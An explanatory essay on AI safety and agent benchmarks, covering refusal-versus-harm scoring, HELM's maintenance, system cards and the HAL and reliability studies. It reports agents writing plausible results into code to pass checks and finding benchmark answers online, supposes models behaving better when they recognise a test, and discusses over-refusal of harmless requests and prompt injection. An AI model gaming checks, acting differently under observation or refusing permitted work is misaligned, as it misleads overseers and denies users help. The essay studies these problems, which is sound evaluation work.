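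Either standard can be reasonable. A company that runs a chatbot for children may not want it to engage with certain topics at all, while a laboratory worried about weapons cares whether an answer would help someone build one. But readers need to know each benchmark's scoring rule to interpret its results. An unsafe rate of 97% on one benchmark and 20% on another doesn't necessarily mean that a model is five times as dangerous in the first benchmark's subject area.

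### What an average assumes about users

A model can fail in two ways: it can help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Reynolds points out that combining the two in one score fixes how much each failure costs and how common harmful requests are. A test made up mostly of harmful requests favours a cautious model, and one made up mostly of harmless requests favours a permissive model. The average cost of a model's errors per request is:

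$$\text{cost}=p\,w\,m+(1-p)\,r$$

Here $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $m$ is the share of harmful requests the model helps with, and $r$ is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The weight $w$ is how many times worse it is to help with a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one.

Take two invented models. The cautious one helps with 2% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones. The permissive one helps with 12% and refuses 4%. If both kinds of failure cost the same, so that $w=1$, the cost is just the share of requests the model gets wrong:

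| Share of requests that are harmful | Cautious model | Permissive model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6% | 10.4% | cautious |
| 50% | 11.0% | 8.0% | permissive |
| 1% | 19.8% | 4.1% | permissive |

The order changes when about 62% of requests are harmful. The models are the same in every row, so changing the mix of prompts could put either one first on a leaderboard.

HELM Safety's average contains a choice like this. If half of XSTest's prompts are harmless and each model fails at the same rates on every benchmark, the average gives harmful prompts seven times the weight of harmless ones, as if 87.5% of users' requests were harmful. This calculation leaves out BBQ, which has no requests to refuse. With these weights, the cautious model would win easily. That mix of requests is unrealistic for a general assistant, most of whose users want help with emails and homework.

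Helping with a serious crime is far worse than annoying a user, and $w$ can account for this. If 1% of requests are harmful, the cautious model becomes the better choice once helping with a harmful request is about 158 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most people would accept a much higher ratio for a request about a biological weapon, but not for a request to write a rude poem, and a single average applies the same ratio to both.

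The same arithmetic can be applied to FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs harmful and harmless requests. On it, o3 had a risk score of 16.01 and refused 7.42% of harmless requests, while Claude Opus 4 had a risk score of 27.61 and refused 2.52%. If 1% of requests are harmful, o3 is the better choice when a missed harm is more than about 42 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. If 10% are harmful, the threshold is about 4 times. An operator who can roughly estimate the share of harmful requests in its traffic can do this calculation, provided the leaderboard publishes both numbers.

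Averaging over kinds of risk has a similar effect. *DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on nine dimensions of risk from advanced AI. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest overall safety score but the lowest score on manipulation, so a buyer worried mainly about manipulation who followed the overall ranking would have picked the worst model for that risk. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but had the top score on another test.

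### Safety or general ability?

A safety score may rise just because models become more capable. For example, accuracy on BBQ can rise when models get better at reading. In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

A safety benchmark whose scores correlate with general ability adds little to what a capability leaderboard already shows, though it could still have some value because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. HarmBench does not seem to have this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 0.981, while Grok-4, a much more capable model from 2025, scored 0.40. General ability can't explain a difference in that direction. The more likely cause is the developers' choices about what their models should refuse.

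*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines four agent safety benchmarks, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It adjusts for general knowledge, measured with MMLU and GPQA, and tests whether the safety scores still correlate with anything else. For the three benchmarks with results for most models, it found no remaining correlation with success on τ²-bench, a test of how well agents complete tasks, so there is no sign that these safety scores reward skill as an agent beyond what knowledge would predict. This doesn't settle whether the scores track knowledge itself, because the adjustment removes the effect of knowledge before the comparison. With around 18 models, a correlation also has to be close to 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily miss a modest one.

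The same study shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm, had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and the apparent trade-off disappeared.

The three benchmarks also ranked the 18 models differently, so a developer can't treat them as interchangeable measures of "agent safety". The strongest link was between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT prompts combined with known jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after the adjustment for knowledge. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A high AgentHarm score is therefore decent evidence that a model will resist other harmful requests, but not much evidence that an agent will avoid mistakes such as deleting the wrong files.

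### Do the labels measure safety?

Sometimes a trivial rule gets a good score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690 on R-Judge, where the model labels cases as safe or unsafe. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent.

This happens because F1 goes up when a model catches unsafe cases but doesn't count the safe cases it labels correctly. Always answering "unsafe" catches every unsafe case, and its precision equals the share of cases that are unsafe, about 53%. A model that caught 60% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones would have an F1 of only 0.64, though it would be far more useful than one that always answers "unsafe".

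*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in six benchmarks for models that read images and text. In these tests, the danger is often in the scene. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. The request is the same, but the model should treat the second scene as unsafe.

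On one benchmark, MSSBench chat, the unsafe photographs tended to have larger file sizes and dimensions. A rule based only on the image's longest side, which answered "unsafe" if it was more than 640 pixels, got 82.3% of the labels right. The rule beat four of seven commercial models and tied with two. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

The commercial models were apparently judging the scenes rather than relying on image size. Barrios and Barrios made a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on it, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, exactly as before. The original benchmark was still flawed, because its score could not distinguish a model that recognized the danger from one that relied on image size.

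The other five benchmarks had no comparable flaw in their image files, and no size rule exceeded 58.2%. In HoliSafe, however, the wording of the request revealed so much that the best of 14 open models could separate safe from unsafe cases with an AUROC of 0.914 without the image. A safety test can fairly include requests that name a danger, but a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can see a danger in a picture.

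A correct label also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Barrios and Barrios asked two small open models about the train photographs in two ways. First they asked each model to classify the scene, and measured the probability it gave to "unsafe":

| Model | Above the rail yard | On the track | Label for the track | Warning in its normal answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8.5% | 26.9% | safe (wrong) | no |
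| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 1.8% | 70.4% | unsafe (right) | no |

Both models rated the track as the riskier place. Qwen3.5-2B still called it safe because the probability it gave to "unsafe" stayed below 50%, which a lower threshold could fix. LFM2.5-VL-3B correctly labeled it unsafe. Then the researchers asked the photographer's question without mentioning safety, and both models explained shutter speeds but didn't mention the trains. Only the second kind of test resembles what a user would experience. Three model judges found the same pattern more widely in the answers of the two models that were best at ranking the scenes by danger.

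These results come from image-and-text benchmarks and mostly small models, so the numbers don't carry over to HELM Safety, but the same checks apply there. Before trusting a column in any safety matrix, a reader can check what a program would score if it always refused, always answered "unsafe" or ignored the part of the input that is supposed to matter.

### From the test to real use

Most of HELM Safety's harmful prompts are direct requests, but people who want to misuse a model don't always ask directly. Kaiyom and colleagues found that nine models scored on average 25.9% worse on HarmBench when the prompts were adversarially altered, with losses from 9.9% for GPT-4o mini to 55.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A high score on direct requests is therefore evidence that a model responds safely to careless or openly malicious users, but much weaker evidence that it does so with determined ones. Because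 the losses vary so much between models, subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for this.

A model might also behave more carefully when it recognises a test, even if it has not seen the questions before, so this problem is distinct from contamination. A one-line request for help with a crime, with no conversation around it, looks artificial to people too. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a benchmark's prompts as tests and helps with 2% of those, but helps with 20% of harmful requests it thinks are real. It would help with 3.8% of the benchmark's prompts and score about 0.96. If it rarely suspected a test in real use, its failure rate there would be about five times as high.

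A fixed list of prompts can't detect this. Reynolds notes that tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers, check whether the model's good behaviour holds up when circumstances change. Evaluators could do the same in a safety matrix by sending each harmful request twice, once on its own and once within a realistic task, such as a long exchange with a customer.

The comparison would need a control, because extra text can change a model's answers for other reasons. Reynolds cites question-answering experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant context made some answers better and others worse, while average accuracy hardly changed. A tester could add a third version of each request that has as much surrounding text as the realistic version but still looks like a test. If the model refused less often only in the realistic version, it would probably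 be recognizing the other versions as tests, and its score on the plain prompts would be too high.

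## Who compares models this way today, and on what?

HELM's team no longer compares models this way, because the project has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026 and its leaderboards accept no new results. Developers now publish results on tests they choose themselves, outside evaluators examine particular models, and a group at Princeton University has built an evaluation grid for agents.

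### What is left of HELM

Under HELM's maintenance policy, volunteers fix significant bugs when they have time and accept changes that keep the software working with companies' interfaces. People can still add a model or scenario to the software if it is "notable", for example because it is widely used or comes from a peer-reviewed paper. The volunteers turn down new features, minor variants of existing models and "homebrew" scenarios. Anyone can copy the code and develop it separately, as long as they credit HELM and don't claim Stanford's endorsement.

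A researcher can run a new model through HELM, but its scores won't appear in the shared table. The last official releases of HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety date from 24 November 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, so the leading models of late 2026 are missing from both.

The policy directs people who need active support to other open-source frameworks. In 2023, Stanford CRFM described BIG-bench, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and OpenAI's evals as similar to HELM. These frameworks can replace HELM's software but not its shared table, because two teams using the same software can still choose different tasks, prompts and settings.

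Adding to an old table also gets harder as time passes. Suppose a tester runs a new model on HELM Safety in 2027 and gets 0.96, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5 in 2025. If one of the original judges is no longer available and another model replaces it, the gap could come from the change of judge. Even if the provider has withdrawn GPT-5 by then, the tester could have the new judge grade GPT-5's old answers, because HELM publishes the models' responses. This would not work for response times, which the tester would have to measure again.

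### Which results do developers highlight?

Many people first learn how good a new model is from its developer's announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in press releases and blog posts for 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model.

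How often the most popular tests appear is a better indication of how hard it is to compare models than the 63.2% figure. If ten developers all reported the same five tests and each added ten of its own, 95% of the benchmarks would be reported by only one developer, yet any two developers would have five tests in common. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most common benchmark was in 24.5%. If announcements included AIME 2025 independently of one another, two picked at random would both include it only 22% of the time.

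Some of this variation is reasonable. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and a mathematics score would not make sense for an image generator. Developers also have good reasons to drop tests that have become too easy. But they also label the same benchmark differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

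Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models. This gives them some control over what counts as a good result, although a company may build a test because no suitable one exists. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. Yet more than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came after that report.

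None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their counts are good evidence that announcements are a poor basis for comparison, but weaker evidence of why developers choose particular tests, because the study examined what companies published, not how they made their decisions.

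### System cards cover more qualities, mostly on separate tests

The study left out system cards, the long technical documents that accompany major releases, and these cover much more than accuracy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November 2026 card section by section, including the sections on biological threats, cybersecurity, harmlessness and the safety of agents. One part of the card deals with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Baack and colleagues found no test of this in the 2025 announcements.

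OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers qualities that had no column in HELM Classic. One is "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and says readers should also consider the evidence that it can recognise tests.

This arrangement is closer to HELM's targeted scenarios, which use different tests for different risks, than to its core grid. One partial exception is ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports both accuracy and efficiency on its tasks. Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while using substantially fewer output tokens. By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a speed increase of up to 30% and a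 price per token for the models as a whole. A customer can't work out from those figures how long a particular job will take or what it will cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic share some specialised tests but may not run them under the same conditions. Anthropic used both ExploitGym and a related test, ExploitBench, in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI ran Astra without the safeguards that ordinary users get, so its scores measure what the model can do rather than what a customer could make it do. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no later model can score higher on that test.

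Safeguards also cause problems for outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how they affected independent evaluations of Claude Fable 5. When the safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's Claude Code software, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Through the programming interface that most evaluators used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. Evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

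That choice can matter more than a real difference between models. Suppose the safeguards flag ten of 100 tasks, Fable solves 81 of the other 90, and Opus solves seven of the flagged ten. Fable's score is 81% if refusals count as failures, 88% if Opus handles the flagged tasks, and 90% if those tasks are left out. All three scoring methods are reasonable, but a table that mixes them can't rank models fairly.

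### A grid of models, agent programs and tasks

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a language model into an agent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) therefore built a three-dimensional grid of models, scaffolds and benchmarks. They found that earlier researchers had compared four or more of HAL's models with the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks. Liang, Bommasani and Mai worked on both HAL and HELM.

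HAL's first results cover nine models and nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. Each cell lists accuracy, cost in dollars and token count. The team ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. HELM Classic cost a similar amount in fees, plus computing time for the open models, but covered 17.4 million queries. Agents are expensive because one attempt can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens.

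Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard shows how little the price of a run can reveal about its quality:

| Benchmark | Scaffold and model | Accuracy | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | SeeAct, GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 |
| Online Mind2Web | Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Tool Calling, o3 | 9.2% | $111 |
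| SciCode | Zero Shot, o4-mini | 9.2% | $1.74 |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Generalist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.0% | $42 |
| τ-bench | Tool Calling, o4-mini | 56.0% | $11 |

Both the model and the scaffold differ within each pair, so these rows can't show which caused the difference in cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that the two interact. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, so giving every model the same scaffold would favour one company's models. HELM has a similar problem with prompts. Using a general-purpose scaffold doesn't easily solve this. It was cheaper than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a programming test, it was less accurate in 11 of 12.

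Changing the scaffold can even change whether a benchmark looks difficult. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with the scaffold the Princeton group had used before, so the earlier scores greatly understated what the model could do. With Claude Code, it scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors, so the group declared the benchmark solved.

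In HAL, higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, since the 21 include ties. Even if extra reasoning made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out lower by chance. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning helped little than that it reduces accuracy. The high setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at much greater length.

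### What the logs reveal

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language-model tool, Docent, to search the agents' logs for particular behaviours. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. In other tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks. These agents could get credit for tasks they had not done.

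The team also found in the logs that failures with the same score can have very different consequences. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's card details while trying to complete the task. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team also used the logs to find faults in the tests. One τ-bench scaffold included real test items among its worked examples. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and removed the scaffold from the results.

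The team checked a sample of the cases Docent flagged, which helps show how many were false alarms but not how many cases Docent missed. The eight discovered answers are therefore better read as a minimum than as a rate.

### How reliable is an agent?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again, which HAL's accuracy scores don't show. They also measured several related qualities on the same tasks, an approach partly inspired by HELM. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

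They divide reliability into four parts:

| Part | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes to the tools' data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success and separates successes from failures |
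| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as making an unauthorised change, and how serious the violations are |

For consistency of results, the team ran each task five times. The score can be written as:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t(1-s_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $s_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Two agents can both have 60% accuracy on ten tasks but score differently. An agent that always completes the same six tasks scores 1, while an agent that completes every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent those six tasks and keep the other four for people, but it could not divide the work this way with the second.

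This metric is only partly independent of accuracy, though Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with 60% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but one with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, because it has too few failures to spread across tasks. Their main measure of predictability, 1 minus the Brier score, also tends to rise with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated agent that always states its average success rate would get 0.75 with 50% accuracy and 0.91 with 90%.

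The robustness scores avoid most of this problem by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy, capped at 1. However, the ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, its robustness is still 1. HELM's worst-case rule would count the ten new failures.

The safety score is:

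$$R_{\text{safety}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. The team reports frequency and severity separately, so readers can tell these agents apart. They also keep safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three parts, so that good consistency can't make up for a rare disaster. Safety here concerns harm done during legitimate tasks, whereas in HELM Safety and AIR-Bench it concerns the refusal of dangerous requests.

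Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The parts improved at very different rates:

- **Consistency** of results remained low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
- **Robustness** to tool failures and format changes was already near the maximum for most models. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and models varied a lot in how well they coped.
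- **Calibration** improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA they were no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. Some of the newest were worse.
- **Safety** violations became less common in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent kind on τ-bench.

Higher accuracy should raise parts of the overall score, so a small gain is more disappointing than it first seems. However, a difference in settings may make the gain look smaller than it is. The team set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness, but reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran at their default settings. Some of their inconsistency could therefore come from random sampling, which the team turned off for older models. That inconsistency would still affect customers who can't change the setting, but it makes the trend over time harder to interpret.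 The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and HAL's results suggest that a different scaffold could change the scores.

Inconsistency matters less when someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures could be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but unacceptable for issuing refunds without supervision.

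### An independent grid or specialised tests?

Specialised tests have advantages over a grid, especially for dangerous capabilities. Their designers can replace old tasks quickly. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the older software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Outside evaluators can also study one model in depth. METR, which tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's September models, and its findings were consistent with one of the company's risk assessments.

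Evidence from outside a score table can also change an assessment. In September, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A table of average scores could easily have missed such incidents. Detailed investigation is probably more useful than another row of scores for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

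Most customers instead need to decide, for example, which of several models should handle refunds or summarise documents. Detailed reports on individual models don't help much if each evaluator used different tasks and settings. Statistical methods such as those behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can link capability scores from separate evaluations, but they can't make up for missing data on consistency or calibration. An organisation that doesn't sell the models also has less reason to choose flattering tests, but its independence can still be limited. For example, OpenAI and Google gave the Princeton group free credits to run their models.

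A grid for this purpose could be much smaller than HELM Classic. Running a few tasks close to the customer's work several times, with more than one scaffold, would measure accuracy, cost and consistency from the same attempts. Rewording the instructions would also test robustness, but would require more runs. Publishing the logs would let outsiders find mistakes like the leaked τ-bench items.

Keeping such a grid current is harder. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that testing it would cost about $20,000. As of November 2026, the Princeton group had stopped adding new models to HAL while it worked on reliability. The newest model among HAL's listed leaders was Claude Opus 4.5, from a year earlier.
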